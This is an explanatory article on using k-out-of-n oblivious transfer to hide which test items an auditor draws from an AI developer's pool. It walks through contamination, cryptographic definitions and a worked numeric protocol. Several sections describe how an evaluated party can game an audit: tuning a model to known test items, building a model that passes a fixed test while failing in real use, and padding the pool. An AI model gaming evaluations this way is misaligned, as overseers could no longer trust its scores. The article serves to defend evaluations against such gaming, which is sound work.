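# Hiding an auditor's choice of test items with oblivious transfer

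## Why an auditor would hide which test items it holds

Oblivious transfer is a cryptographic protocol in which a chooser receives some of the items a sender holds. The sender does not learn which items the chooser picked, and the chooser learns nothing about the rest. *Design and Analysis of Secure Exam Protocols* (2015) defines it this way and uses it to give exam candidates pseudonyms. Cryptographers call the protocol k-out-of-n oblivious transfer when the chooser receives k of the sender's n items.

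An auditor could use the same protocol to test AI models. Suppose an AI developer holds 10,000 test items, each with a question or task and whatever a grader needs to mark the answer. An outside auditor wants to test the developer's model on 200 of them. The 10,000 items are the pool, and the 200 the auditor receives are the draw. The developer is the sender and the auditor is the chooser.

The ordinary ways of handing over 200 items from a pool of 10,000 all reveal too much to one side. If the auditor sends a list of item numbers, the developer knows which items were chosen. If the developer makes the selection, it also knows, and it can favour items that its model handles well. If the developer hands over the whole pool and lets the auditor pick in private, the auditor receives 9,800 items it didn't need. With oblivious transfer, the auditor gets only its 200 items. If it picked them at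 random, the developer still knows only that each item had a 1 in 50 chance of being chosen.

### What a developer can do with a known test

People read a test score as evidence of how a model would do on questions that weren't on the test. This inference works when the test is held out, meaning that the developer didn't use its items to build the model. Contamination, the accidental or deliberate inclusion of test items in a model's training data, undermines the inference. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4, which solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. A developer can also undermine the inference by tuning to the test, which means changing the model so that it does better on those particular items without a matching gain in the ability they are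 supposed to measure.

Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell (2018) note in *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* that Volkswagen designed diesel engines to run differently during emissions tests, and that some Fiat engines reportedly turned off their emission controls after 22 minutes, two minutes longer than the German test. They add that such behaviour need not be malicious, since people who work towards a measure can come to see it as the definition of quality.

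*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to software auditing. According to a 2025 Reuters report cited in the paper, Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. It then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what turned up, which was cheaper than verifying advertisers systematically. Meta could do this without access to the regulators' files because it could see what they searched for.

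Buchsbaum and colleagues state the general difficulty as a lemma. Let X be an infinite set of possible inputs, let T(x) be the correct output for input x, and suppose there are at least two possible outputs. For any finite set S of test inputs and any probability distribution μ over the inputs that occur in real use, there is a model M that answers every input in S correctly and is wrong in real use with probability 1 − μ(S), where μ(S) is the probability that an input in real use belongs to S.

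The proof constructs M to return the correct output on every input in S and an incorrect output on every other input. An incorrect output always exists because there are at least two possible outputs. If S is a test of 200 questions and people can ask M anything, M is wrong on nearly all possible questions.

The lemma shows only that such a model can exist, and nobody would sell one, but milder versions are easy to make. Suppose a model can solve 60% of items like those in the pool without memorised answers, so that it scores about 120 out of 200 on an honest test on the draw. If the developer knows the draw, it could have the model memorise the answers to 40 of the 80 items it would miss, raising the score to 80%. Without knowing the draw, the developer would have to choose those 40 from the roughly 4,000 items in the pool that the model gets wrong. On average, fewer than one of them would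 be in the draw, so the expected gain is less than half a percentage point.

Buchsbaum and colleagues point out that a score on a random test is guaranteed to be a good estimate of general performance only if the model is independent of the test. M was made from the test, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. They describe two solutions. A regulator could require the developer to choose its model from a restricted class, for which theory guarantees that test scores carry over, but it would then have to verify that the developer never tried anything outside the class during development. The other solution is to keep the test secret from the developer.

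The second way is the practical one, and an auditor has several options for doing it. It can write a fresh test for every model, which is expensive when people have to create and label each item. It can use a test once, on a fixed date, as the College Board does with the SAT, the American college admission exam. In 2017, 7 forms of the exam were enough for 1.8 million students. Or it can keep one test secret and run it by secure computation, in which the two sides compute a score together without showing each other the test or the model.

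Drawing items by oblivious transfer takes less work than writing a fresh test, because the items already exist and only the selection is new. It also protects less. The developer has read all 10,000 items, and the lemma holds for a test of that size just as it does for a test of 200, so hiding the draw does not hinder a developer who is willing to tune to the entire pool.

Economists have studied how this kind of uncertainty affects effort. Truong and colleagues draw on a 2018 model by Ederer and co-authors in which a principal rewards an agent on several measures and announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights. The agent then has to spread its effort across the measures. This can work better than any scheme whose weights are announced in advance if the agent dislikes risk and knows more than the principal about its own strengths. Both conditions are plausible for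 an AI developer facing an auditor, but Truong and colleagues warn that such results are sensitive to the assumptions, and that openness can work better when agents respond to a known test by really improving.

### Why the developer has the items at all

An auditor worried about tuning would do best to write its own items and show them to nobody, but often it can't. Good items are costly, and the developer may have written them or paid for them. Some are also dangerous to share, because a test of skill in cyberattacks or biology can contain the information it is meant to track. A developer with 10,000 such items has good reason not to give a full copy to every auditor who asks.

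FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems made by the nonprofit Epoch AI, is a real case of a developer owning a test. In January 2025, after complaints about undisclosed funding, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would get only the problem statements. Epoch AI could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

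The safeguard against OpenAI training on the FrontierMath problems was a promise. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI described it as a "verbal agreement" in a statement quoted under the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer was unimpressed by the holdout set because OpenAI would still own and see the questions. He thought a proper test would use problems that no one at OpenAI had seen in advance.

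Romer's objection has since grown stronger. In early 2025, a developer with only the problem statements would have had to pay mathematicians for most of the answers. By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its GPT-5.6 Sol solved 89% of the main set, according to *FrontierMath*, a wiki-style reference page on systems-analysis.ru. A company with such a model can use it to produce most of the solutions.

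Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the June 2026 version of the benchmark, which corrected errors in 42% of the problems. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted those problems, which suggests that good items are hard to produce. The new version has 338 problems, 12 of them public, and OpenAI has "exclusive access to a subset". According to systems-analysis.ru, the hardest tier originally had 30 problems open to OpenAI and 20 held back.

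Oblivious transfer would add little to FrontierMath. Epoch AI made the problems and knows all of them, so it could choose a secret subset with a random number generator. The protocol is meant for cases where the auditor has never seen the pool and the owner does not want to reveal all of it.

### What each side wants to keep secret

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, use sets to describe the conflict between the model owner and the evaluator. Each side has a private set of information that it knows and wants to keep from the other, and a required set that it needs from the other. Information here includes access to models and datasets, as well as assurances. A privacy problem exists when one side requires something in the other's private set. When this happens in both directions, they call it a mutual privacy problem.

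Bucknall and colleagues list what a model's owner may want to protect, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture, the training methods and data, and the details of its safeguards. Evaluators want to protect their test items, and sometimes also their methods and metrics. Current practice protects the owner much better than the evaluator. Evaluators usually reach a model through an interface that the owner runs, so the owner can see every item they send, and they have to trust the owner's word that it keeps no logs. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why OpenAI's o3 took only the "semi-private" version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI and never the fully private one.

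Bucknall and colleagues assume that the test belongs to the evaluator, so their analysis needs some adjusting for the 10,000 items. Here the pool is part of what the developer keeps private, and the auditor needs 200 items from it. The auditor's own secret is much smaller, a list of 200 item numbers. The paper also notes that owners, here the developer, want assurance that evaluators stay within agreed bounds, and may want to watch the evaluator's activities to get it. Watching which items the auditor takes would reveal the draw. Oblivious transfer removes this conflict because the protocol itself limits the auditor to 200 items, so the developer has no need to watch.

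Bucknall and colleagues discuss two arguments against secrecy, but neither is a strong argument against hiding a draw. The first is that outsiders can't judge the quality of an evaluation they can't see. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and its design public, and an auditor can likewise publish its sampling rule and scoring method without revealing the draw. The second is that a developer can help if it knows what the evaluator is doing. After ARC (now METR) audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have made the audit more successful had they known more about ARC's approach. When only the draw is hidden, the developer still knows every item in the pool and can give advice on all of them.

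As of December 2026, no published AI evaluation appears to draw its items by oblivious transfer. Its use for this purpose is an inference from cryptographic theory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) uses an enclave, a hardware-protected environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read, to protect both a secret test and a secret model, but the evaluator supplies its own items.

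The most similar protocol, by Godinot and colleagues, checks whether a classifier treats two groups of people equally. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of cases, and the company records its model's answer to each. The auditor then reads some of the answers using private information retrieval, a technique that hides from the holder of a database which entry someone looks up. The auditor's selection is secret, as in oblivious transfer, but the auditor chooses among answers, and both sides know all the questions.

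Their calculations show roughly how much hiding the selection helps an auditor. In an ordinary audit on 400 known cases, split evenly between the groups, a company can hide a disparity of one percentage point by changing two answers. They also studied a model trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. To hide half of the model's racial disparity, the company had to falsify 39 answers when it knew the audit cases and 156 when the cases were a hidden half of a larger set. If the auditor already knew the honest answers to 50 cases, its chance of catching the company rose from 68% to 90%. That advantage depends on the auditor having some honest answers to compare with, which hiding the selection does not provide.

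### Some terms from cryptography

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that share one, so a hash can be used to identify the data. Trask and colleagues have the enclave issue a signed hash of the software it is running, which each party checks against the software it expects before sending any data. A developer could publish a hash of the file with its 10,000 items. If the developer later changed even a comma, the file would no longer match the published hash.

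A commitment is a published value that fixes some data without revealing them. A plain hash doesn't hide data that are easy to guess. If the auditor published the hash of a single item number, the developer could hash every number from 1 to 10,000 and see which one matched. The auditor can prevent this by adding a long random string to the number before hashing. To open the commitment later, the auditor reveals the number and the string, and anyone can repeat the calculation. In the protocol of Godinot and colleagues, the company commits to its answers before the auditor reads any, so it cannot change them halfway through.

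Protocols also differ in the kinds of misbehavior they protect against. A semi-honest party follows the instructions but tries to infer what it can from the messages it receives. For example, a semi-honest developer would run the transfer correctly, but save everything and search it for traces of the draw. A malicious party may deviate from the instructions in any way. A malicious developer might send corrupted items, and a malicious auditor might try to extract a 201st item. Buchsbaum and colleagues advise using protocols that withstand malicious parties where possible.

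Finally, security can be unconditional or computational. It is unconditional (or information-theoretic) if the messages do not contain the secret, so that no amount of computing power would reveal it. It is computational if the messages do determine the secret but extracting it would require solving a problem that nobody can solve in a feasible time. Godinot and colleagues explain that private information retrieval exists in both kinds. Spreading the database over several servers that do not collude can give unconditional privacy, while single-server versions usually rely on certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) being hard to solve. The difference matters to an audit partly because computational protection may not last. A developer that saved the messages might work out the draw in twenty years, when the score no longer matters to anyone but items with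 dangerous contents may still need to be secret.

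## What k-out-of-n oblivious transfer guarantees

Cryptographers define oblivious transfer by comparing it with an exchange that replaces cryptography with a third party whom both the developer and the auditor trust. *Computationally Secure Oblivious Transfer* (Naor and Pinkas, 2005) calls this party Charlie. The developer gives Charlie its 10,000 test items, and the auditor gives Charlie a list of 200 item numbers. Charlie gives the auditor those 200 items and tells the developer nothing. This is the ideal version of the task, and a real protocol is secure if it provides the same guarantees without Charlie.

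Even in the ideal version, both sides know n and k, here 10,000 and 200. They also know how long the items are, because the definitions treat every item as a string of the same length. A developer whose items vary in length has to pad the shorter ones.

### The two requirements

A protocol is correct if the auditor receives the items it selected whenever both sides follow the steps. To be secure, it must also meet one requirement for each side.

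The chooser's privacy concerns the sender's view, which is everything the sender sees during the protocol. Naor and Pinkas require that for any items, any two selections and any efficient program playing the sender, the two resulting views are computationally indistinguishable. They state this for a single item. Chu and Tzeng, in *Efficient k-out-of-n Oblivious Transfer Schemes with Adaptive and Non-Adaptive Queries*, state it for sets of k items. Let C and C′ be two possible draws, and let D be any efficient program that reads a view and outputs 0 or 1. Then

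|Pr[D(view for C) = 1] − Pr[D(view for C′) = 1]| ≤ 1/p(s)

must hold for every polynomial p once s is large enough. Here s is the security parameter, which is roughly the length of the keys. If the two views have exactly the same distribution, the difference is zero even for a program with unlimited time, and the chooser's privacy is unconditional.

The requirement can be pictured as a game in which the developer names two draws, perhaps the 200 easiest items and the 200 hardest. The auditor tosses a coin to pick one and runs the transfer, and the developer guesses which draw the auditor picked. If the difference above is at most ε, the guess is right with probability at most 1/2 + ε/2. This must hold even if the developer writes the items itself and departs from the protocol.

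Defining the sender's privacy requires the comparison with Charlie, because the auditor should learn 200 items and no more. For every efficient program A′ that plays the auditor in the real protocol, there must be an efficient program A″ that deals only with Charlie and whose output is computationally indistinguishable from that of A′ for any pool. So anything an auditor can work out from the real messages, it could also have worked out from 200 items of its choice.

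For a semi-honest auditor, Chu and Tzeng use a simpler condition, that the unselected items look like random strings. The comparison with Charlie works better when items resemble each other. Suppose the pool contains 50 versions of one word problem with different numbers. An auditor who receives one version can guess a lot about the other 49, but it could do the same with Charlie, so this isn't a flaw in the protocol.

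### From chance to choice

In the first oblivious transfer protocol, neither party chose what the recipient would learn. Rabin (1981), in *How to Exchange Secrets with Oblivious Transfer*, described two people who each hold the password to the other's file and want to swap passwords without a trusted intermediary. In Rabin's protocol, the sender multiplies two large primes and sends the product m. The recipient picks a secret number x and sends back the remainder when x² is divided by m. The sender then uses the primes to compute a square root of that remainder modulo m and returns it.

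Such a remainder normally has four square roots. With m = 77 and x = 10, the remainder is 23, and its roots are 10, 67, 32 and 45. If the sender returns 10 or 67 (which is −10 modulo 77), the recipient learns nothing new. If the sender returns 32 or 45, the recipient can factor 77, because 32 − 10 = 22 shares the factor 11 with 77 and 45 − 10 = 35 shares the factor 7. The recipient therefore gets the factors with probability 1/2. The sender doesn't know which root the recipient started from, so it can't tell whether the recipient got them.

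*A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) uses two secrets instead of one. In this version of 1-out-of-2 oblivious transfer, the recipient gets exactly one secret, still selected by chance, with probability 1/2 for each, and the sender doesn't learn which.

In *All-or-Nothing Disclosure of Secrets* (1986), Brassard, Crépeau and Robert let the recipient choose which secret to receive, and called this their "major novelty". They imagined a spy who sells state secrets one at a time from a catalogue of titles. A buyer wouldn't pay for a random secret, but wouldn't want the spy to know which title it bought, since the spy could sell that information too. "All or nothing" means that once the buyer has learned anything about one secret, it can learn nothing about the rest. In particular, the buyer must not get the exclusive-or of two secrets, because a codebreaker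 can usually recover both texts from this bit-by-bit combination if they are in plain English. Brassard and colleagues credit Stephen Wiesner with using quantum methods to solve the problem for up to three secrets more than 15 years earlier.

An auditor who samples at random could almost manage without choosing the items. In *Insecurity of Quantum Two-Party Computation with Applications to Cheat-Sensitive Protocols*, Hänggi and Winkler (2024) describe a general form of Rabin's transfer in which a message arrives with any fixed probability. If each of the 10,000 items arrived with probability 1/50, the auditor would receive 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 14. With k-out-of-n transfer, the auditor receives exactly 200 and can take 50 from each of four subjects, provided the developer labels the items by subject.

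The obvious way to retrieve k items is to run a 1-out-of-n protocol k times, but this takes k times as much work. Naor and Pinkas published a more efficient k-out-of-n protocol in 1999, but it works only when k is below about the fourth root of n, which is 10 for 10,000 items. Chu and Tzeng's protocols don't have this limit.

Naor and Pinkas also introduced adaptive selection, in which the chooser picks each item after reading the previous ones. At every step, the sender must be unable to distinguish any two possible next choices, whatever the chooser has already received. An auditor could use this to follow up a surprising result with similar items. In Chu and Tzeng's adaptive version, the two sides don't have to fix k in advance, so the auditor could continue until its estimate was precise enough. The developer would, however, see how many items the auditor took and when.

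### Why one guarantee has to be computational

A protocol in which two parties only exchange messages can't make both guarantees unconditional. *Relativistic quantum cryptography* (Kaniewski, 2015) gives an informal argument for this, which runs as follows for the 10,000 items.

Suppose the auditor's privacy as chooser is unconditional, and it has selected item 7 but not item 8. The messages it sent must have been just as likely if it had wanted item 8. So some string of private random numbers would have led an auditor wanting item 8 to send the same messages, receive the same replies and decode item 8 from them. An auditor with unlimited computing power can search for that string after the transfer and use it to decode item 8, then do the same for every other item in the pool.

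Quantum messages don't help, because Hänggi and Winkler construct an attack that works on any quantum protocol over noiseless channels. It lets a chooser with unlimited computing power compute all of the sender's items with high probability. The chooser attacks after the protocol has ended, so the sender can't detect it. This also rules out weaker protocols that would allow cheating but give the victim some chance of noticing.

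Kaniewski lists assumptions that avoid the impossibility. The parties might share correlated random data from the start, communicate over a noisy channel, or have limited memory. They might also send agents to separate places and rely on the speed of light to stop them from conferring. Trusting a third party works too, but it makes the protocol unnecessary. The usual solution is to make one of the guarantees computational.

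Whether the draw or the unselected items should get the permanent guarantee depends on the pool. In Chu and Tzeng's protocols, the draw stays secret forever, but the unselected items stay secret only as long as certain problems related to discrete logarithms stay hard. A large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms, so an auditor who saved the messages might one day read the other 9,800 items. If the pool contains dangerous biology questions, the unselected items need the permanent guarantee more than the draw does.

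Stanford's lecture notes *Oblivious Transfer (OT)* present a protocol from 2000 with the opposite arrangement, also by Naor and Pinkas. No amount of computing power would recover the unselected item, but the secrecy of the choice depends on a problem of the same family. A developer with dangerous items should prefer this kind of protocol, and the auditor has little reason to object if the draw only needs to stay secret for a few months.

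Oblivious transfer also needs the right type of hard problem. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptographers believe that the usual hash functions are one-way. One-way functions are enough for commitments, digital signatures and encryption between people who already share a key, but they are not known to be enough for oblivious transfer.

Oblivious transfer would let two strangers agree on a secret key over a tapped line. The sender offers two random strings, the chooser selects the first, and they use it as their key. If the chooser had selected the second string, even the chooser couldn't have read the first, so an eavesdropper couldn't have either. The messages look the same whichever string the chooser selects, so the eavesdropper still can't read the first string when the chooser selects it.

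In 1989 Impagliazzo and Rudich showed that no black-box construction can get key agreement from a one-way function. A black-box construction uses the function only by feeding it inputs and reading its outputs. Naor and Pinkas conclude that no black-box construction can get oblivious transfer from one-way functions either. A non-black-box construction might still exist. Barhoush and Behera (2026), in *Quantum Cryptomania with Classical Communication without One-Way Functions*, say it is an open question whether one exists for public-key encryption.

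In practice, a developer and an auditor need public-key cryptography, which Naor and Pinkas describe as several orders of magnitude slower than hashing. Nearly every known public-key system can also provide oblivious transfer, so this requirement isn't very restrictive. With a quantum link between them, one-way functions that resist quantum computers would be enough, as Hoover, Persiano and Yeo (2026) explain in *On the (Quantum) Communication Complexity of Secure MPC from a Random Oracle*. *Toward multi-purpose quantum communication networks* (2026) describes a working implementation of quantum oblivious transfer, but few auditors have the equipment.

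### Private information retrieval and other relatives

Private information retrieval, which Godinot and colleagues used in their fairness audit, aims to hide the user's choice while sending less data than the whole database. It doesn't have to protect the entries the user didn't choose. Symmetric private information retrieval protects those too, so it is oblivious transfer with little communication. The table extends a comparison by Naor and Pinkas to include Rabin's version.

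| Protocol | What decides which items arrive | Hides this from the sender | Protects the other items | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-out-of-n oblivious transfer | The chooser | Yes | Yes | Usually grows in proportion to the pool |
| Private information retrieval | The chooser | Yes | Not necessarily | Less than the pool |
| Symmetric private information retrieval | The chooser | Yes | Yes | Less than the pool |
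| Rabin's oblivious transfer | Chance | Yes | There is only one item | One short exchange |

The difference between the first two rows is clearest when the chooser's privacy is unconditional and there is only one server. Hänggi and Winkler note that private information retrieval is then essentially no better than sending the user the whole database. In the audit, that would mean giving the auditor all 10,000 items.

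With computational privacy, private retrieval and oblivious transfer are closely related. Hoover and colleagues point out that any single-server private retrieval protocol that sends less than the whole database can be used to build oblivious transfer. Naor and Pinkas make private retrieval symmetric by encrypting every entry, giving the user the key to one entry by oblivious transfer, and letting the user fetch that entry by private retrieval.

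An audit has little need to reduce communication. If an item is 20 kilobytes, the pool is 200 megabytes, which an ordinary connection can send in minutes. Naor and Pinkas already preferred plain oblivious transfer in 2005, because sending gigabytes was easy and single-server retrieval required heavy computation on the whole database for each request.

### Sampling a search engine's index

Naor and Pinkas also described a use for oblivious transfer, called oblivious sampling, that closely resembles auditing an AI model. They credit the problem to Andrei Broder. A search company claims to have the largest index of web pages. An outsider could check this by sampling addresses from the company's list and searching for those pages through the public website, but the company won't hand over the list because it is a trade secret.

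The engine must not find out which addresses are in the sample either. Collecting addresses is much easier than indexing the pages behind them, so an engine with an inflated list could quickly index just the sampled pages, just as a developer could tune a model to a known sample of test items. Naor and Pinkas propose that the outsider obtain the addresses by oblivious transfer and then search for them quickly, because the searches themselves show the engine which pages the outsider is interested in.

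A dishonest engine could still make its list look longer by entering each address several times. Naor and Pinkas suggest that the outsider show the engine some of the sampled addresses and ask which position in the list each one came from. If every address appears c times, the engine can only guess which copy the outsider sampled, with probability 1/c of being right. An engine that had doubled its list would answer correctly for ten addresses about once in a thousand attempts.

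An AI developer might pad a pool in the same way, since tuning to 5,000 different items listed twice takes only half as much work as tuning to 10,000 different items. The auditor would probably notice exact copies, because a random draw of 200 items from that pool contains at least one repeat about 87% of the time. The auditor could also ask the developer for the positions of drawn items, but only after the test, because each question reveals part of the draw. Neither check works if the developer rewords the copies, since the drawn items then all differ and the developer can tell which version the auditor is asking about. The auditor therefore has to read the items to look for near-duplicates.

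### Hard cases

The chooser's privacy guarantee covers only what the protocol's messages reveal, so it doesn't protect an auditor whose choices are predictable. If the auditor always takes the 200 items labelled "hard", the developer knows the draw before the transfer begins. If the auditor seeds a random number generator with the day's date, a developer who knows the program and the year has at most 366 draws to consider. The protocol still meets its guarantee in both cases, because the developer learns nothing new from the messages. A uniformly random draw is much harder to guess, since the number of ways to choose 200 items from 10,000 has 425 digits.

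When k equals n, the only possible selection is every item, so both requirements hold trivially and nothing is secret. Chu and Tzeng exclude this case by requiring k < n, but a k close to n hides little more. An auditor who takes 9,999 of 10,000 items has 10,000 possible selections, yet the developer can be 99.99% sure that the auditor chose any particular item.

Protection is therefore better measured by how much hiding the draw adds to the work of tuning than by the number of possible draws. The number of possible draws is largest at k = 5,000, even though every item then has an even chance of being drawn. In the earlier example, a developer who knew the draw could gain 20 percentage points by memorising 40 answers. Without knowing the draw, the developer would need to memorise about 2,000 from across the pool. In general, hiding the draw multiplies the work by n/k, which is 50 for the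 audit of 200 items, 2 for an audit of half the pool, and 1 when the auditor takes everything.

An auditor can tell someone which items it holds without breaking the protocol's rules. It can also publish its 200 items, because the sender's privacy covers only the unselected ones. Charlie couldn't prevent either disclosure. If 50 auditors each drew 200 items independently at random and shared them, they would have about 64% of the pool. Only contracts or a limit on the number of audits can prevent such sharing from exposing that much.

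### What the guarantee leaves out

Charlie would pass on whatever the developer supplied, including trivial questions and wrong answers. Brassard and colleagues assume the sender is "not about to send junk", and they don't cover how to check the secrets because that depends too much on the application. Even and colleagues considered only secrets that the recipient can recognise on arrival, such as a digital signature, and argued that receiving an unrecognisable message means nothing. A test item is only partly recognisable. The auditor can see whether a question makes sense and can often check the answer, but can't tell from the text alone whether the item belongs to the pool the two sides agreed on.

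The developer might, for example, change the items between one transfer and the next. Naor and Pinkas address this by having the sender commit to all the items once and then transfer only the keys that open the commitments. Chu and Tzeng mention a similar remedy, in which the sender posts commitments publicly and then proves, without revealing the items, that the encrypted versions match the commitments. They don't build this into their protocols and consider only a semi-honest sender, arguing that in most applications the sender follows the protocol faithfully. An auditor who trusted the developer to do so would have less reason to hide its choice of items.

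The guarantee about the sender's view covers only the transfer. If the developer corrupts one item and the auditor complains, the developer learns something about which items the auditor drew. Running the test also reveals something about the draw if the auditor has to submit its 200 items to a model that runs on the developer's computers.

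## A protocol step by step, with numbers

The second of Chu and Tzeng's two k-out-of-n schemes suits an audit better because its proof covers a malicious auditor and it needs far less computation. The developer encrypts each of the 10,000 items with its own key and sends the auditor the whole encrypted pool. Every key depends on the developer's secret number x, so the auditor can't compute any of them alone. The auditor sends the developer 200 disguised requests, the developer applies x to each, and the auditor removes the disguises to get 200 keys.

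### The steps

The calculations take place in a group, which here means a set of numbers whose products are also in the set. A toy version uses the powers of 2 modulo 23, which are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which the sequence repeats. The number of members, 11, is the group's order, and 2 generates the group. Multiplying two members adds their exponents modulo 11. For example, 8 × 16 = 2³ × 2⁴ = 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23.

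Computing a power from its exponent is easy. Finding the exponent from the power, called computing a discrete logarithm, takes at most eleven tries in the toy group. In a suitable group with about 2²⁵⁶ members, no known method lets an ordinary computer do it in a feasible time.

Let g generate a group of prime order q. Both sides know the hash functions H₁, which maps an item number i to a group element wᵢ, and H₂, which maps a group element to a string as long as an item. The symbol ⊕ denotes bitwise exclusive-or. Applying it twice with the same string restores the original.

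1. For each item number s that it wants, the auditor computes w_s = H₁(s), picks a random mask a, and sends A = w_s · gᵃ.
2. The developer picks a secret x, computes y = gˣ, and raises each request to the power x, giving D = Aˣ.
3. The developer computes the key Kᵢ = wᵢˣ for every item mᵢ in the pool and encrypts the item as cᵢ = mᵢ ⊕ H₂(Kᵢ). It sends y, the answers D and all the encrypted items.
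4. For each item it wanted, the auditor computes K_s = D / yᵃ and recovers m_s = c_s ⊕ H₂(K_s).

The division in step 4 works because D = (w_s · gᵃ)ˣ = w_sˣ · gᵃˣ, and yᵃ is also gᵃˣ. Dividing D by yᵃ leaves w_sˣ, which is the key.

Suppose the pool has four items, whose numbers hash to 3, 4, 6 and 9, and the auditor wants items 2 and 4. It picks the masks 3 and 5. For item 2 it computes 4 × 2³ = 32, which is 9 modulo 23. For item 4 it computes 9 × 2⁵ = 288, which is 12 modulo 23. The auditor sends 9 and 12.

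The developer picks x = 7 and computes y = 2⁷ = 13. It raises the two requests to the seventh power and gets 4 and 16. It also computes a key for each item. If the items are five bits long and H₂ just writes the key in binary, the developer's side looks like this:

| Item | Hash w | Key w⁷ | Contents | Encrypted contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 11001 | 11011 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 10110 | 11110 |
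| 3 | 6 | 3 | 00111 | 00100 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 01101 | 01001 |

The auditor receives 13, the answers 4 and 16, and the last column. For item 2 it computes 13³ = 12 and divides 4 by 12, which gives 8 because 8 × 12 = 96 leaves remainder 4 when divided by 23. For item 4 it computes 13⁵ = 4 and divides 16 by 4, which gives 4. These keys turn 11110 back into 10110 and 01001 back into 01101.

### Why the developer can't tell which items the auditor chose

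The developer knows all four hashes, so it can work out which mask would turn each one into the request 9. The mask would be 8 for item 1, 3 for item 2, 7 for item 3 and 0 for item 4. If the auditor picks each mask from 0 to 10 with equal probability, the request 9 is equally likely whichever item the auditor wants. The same holds for the request 12, where the masks would be 2, 8, 1 and 5. Every possible draw fits the two requests with exactly one pair of masks, so neither knowing x nor having more computing power helps the developer identify the draw.

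Chu and Tzeng exclude the mask 0, which leaves a small gap in this argument. In the toy case, the developer could infer from the request 9 that the auditor did not want item 4. With 2²⁵⁶ group members, the chance of such a coincidence is negligible, but allowing 0 takes no extra work and makes the secrecy exact.

The masks matter more in practice. If the auditor used the same mask for two requests, the developer could divide one request by the other, which would cancel the mask and leave the ratio of two hashes. The developer could then compare that ratio with those of all 50 million or so pairs of items and find the two the auditor wanted. The masks must also be truly random for the secrecy to be unconditional. Software normally stretches a short random seed into as many bits as a program needs, and a developer with unlimited time could try every seed. An auditor who wants unconditional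 secrecy needs only 6.4 kilobytes of true randomness for 200 masks of 256 bits.

### Why the auditor can't get a 201st key

A malicious auditor might try to get two keys from one request. In the toy case, it could multiply the hashes of items 1 and 2 to get 12 and send that without a mask. The developer would return 12⁷ = 16, the product of the keys 2 and 8. The auditor would then know the product but neither key, and H₂ produces the right string only from the exact key. To separate the keys, it would have to request one of them, making two requests for two keys. Each such product acts like one equation in the unknown keys, and 200 equations can't determine 201 keys.

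An auditor might have a cleverer method, so the proof needs an assumption that covers any efficient one. Chu and Tzeng use the chosen-target computational Diffie–Hellman assumption, which they take from a 2003 paper by Alexandra Boldyreva. It concerns an efficient program that is given g and gˣ but not x. The program can request any number of random group members and can have any k members of its choice raised to the power x. The assumption is that the program still has only a negligible chance of producing the correct x-th powers of k + 1 of the random members. In the audit, the random members are the hashes and the k powers are the developer's answers. An efficient method for obtaining 201 keys from 200 answers would therefore violate the assumption.

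The proof treats both hash functions as random oracles, idealised functions that return a fresh random value for each new input. Real hash functions are fixed programs. *Extending Oblivious Transfers Efficiently*, by Ishai, Kilian and colleagues, mentions an example by Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi of a protocol that is secure with an ideal random function and insecure with any real one. Cryptographers still rely on this kind of proof for many practical systems, and no known attack on this scheme exploits the difference between real hash functions and random oracles.

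A poor choice of H₁ could still break the scheme. If H₁ uses the simplest method, which is to hash the item number to an ordinary number e and compute gᵉ, the item's key is gᵉˣ = yᵉ, which anyone can compute from y. In the toy case, 3 = 2⁸, so e = 8 and the key to item 1 is 13⁸ = 2. The auditor could open all 10,000 items this way without making a request. To prevent this, H₁ has to produce group members whose discrete logarithms nobody knows. Standard methods for this exist, and *RFC 9497* (Davidson, Faz-Hernandez and colleagues, 2023), which specifies a closely related protocol, includes one.

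The developer also needs a new x whenever it changes the pool. If it corrected some items, as Epoch AI did in FrontierMath, and sent the new pool locked with the old keys, the exclusive-or of an item's old and new encryptions would equal the exclusive-or of its two versions. Unchanged items would give all zeros, so the auditor could see which of the 10,000 items had changed and often work out part of their text. It could also read the new versions of its 200 items without asking.

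### What the audit would cost

The auditor sends one group member for each item it wants, or 200 messages. The developer sends back 10,201 messages: y, 200 answers and 10,000 encrypted items. Most of the public-key work is raising group members to powers, which the auditor does 400 times, twice per item, and the developer does 10,201 times.

The same scheme works with much shorter messages if points on an elliptic curve replace the whole numbers modulo p. SUPERCOP's *Test results for amd64, phoenix, crypto_scalarmult/nistp256* (2025) lists 389,929 processor cycles for one of the operations counted above on the widely used curve P-256. The test ran on a 2023 laptop processor with a speed of 4.3 GHz, according to eBATS's *Measurements of public-key Diffie–Hellman secret-sharing systems* (2026), so each operation takes about 91 microseconds. On one core, the developer's share of the work would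 take 0.93 seconds and the auditor's 0.04 seconds, plus some time for hashing and for encrypting the items.

A point on P-256 takes 64 bytes, so the requests come to 13 kilobytes and the answers to about the same. The encrypted pool is 200 megabytes if each item is 20 kilobytes. Sending the pool over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes 16 seconds, which is longer than the cryptography takes.

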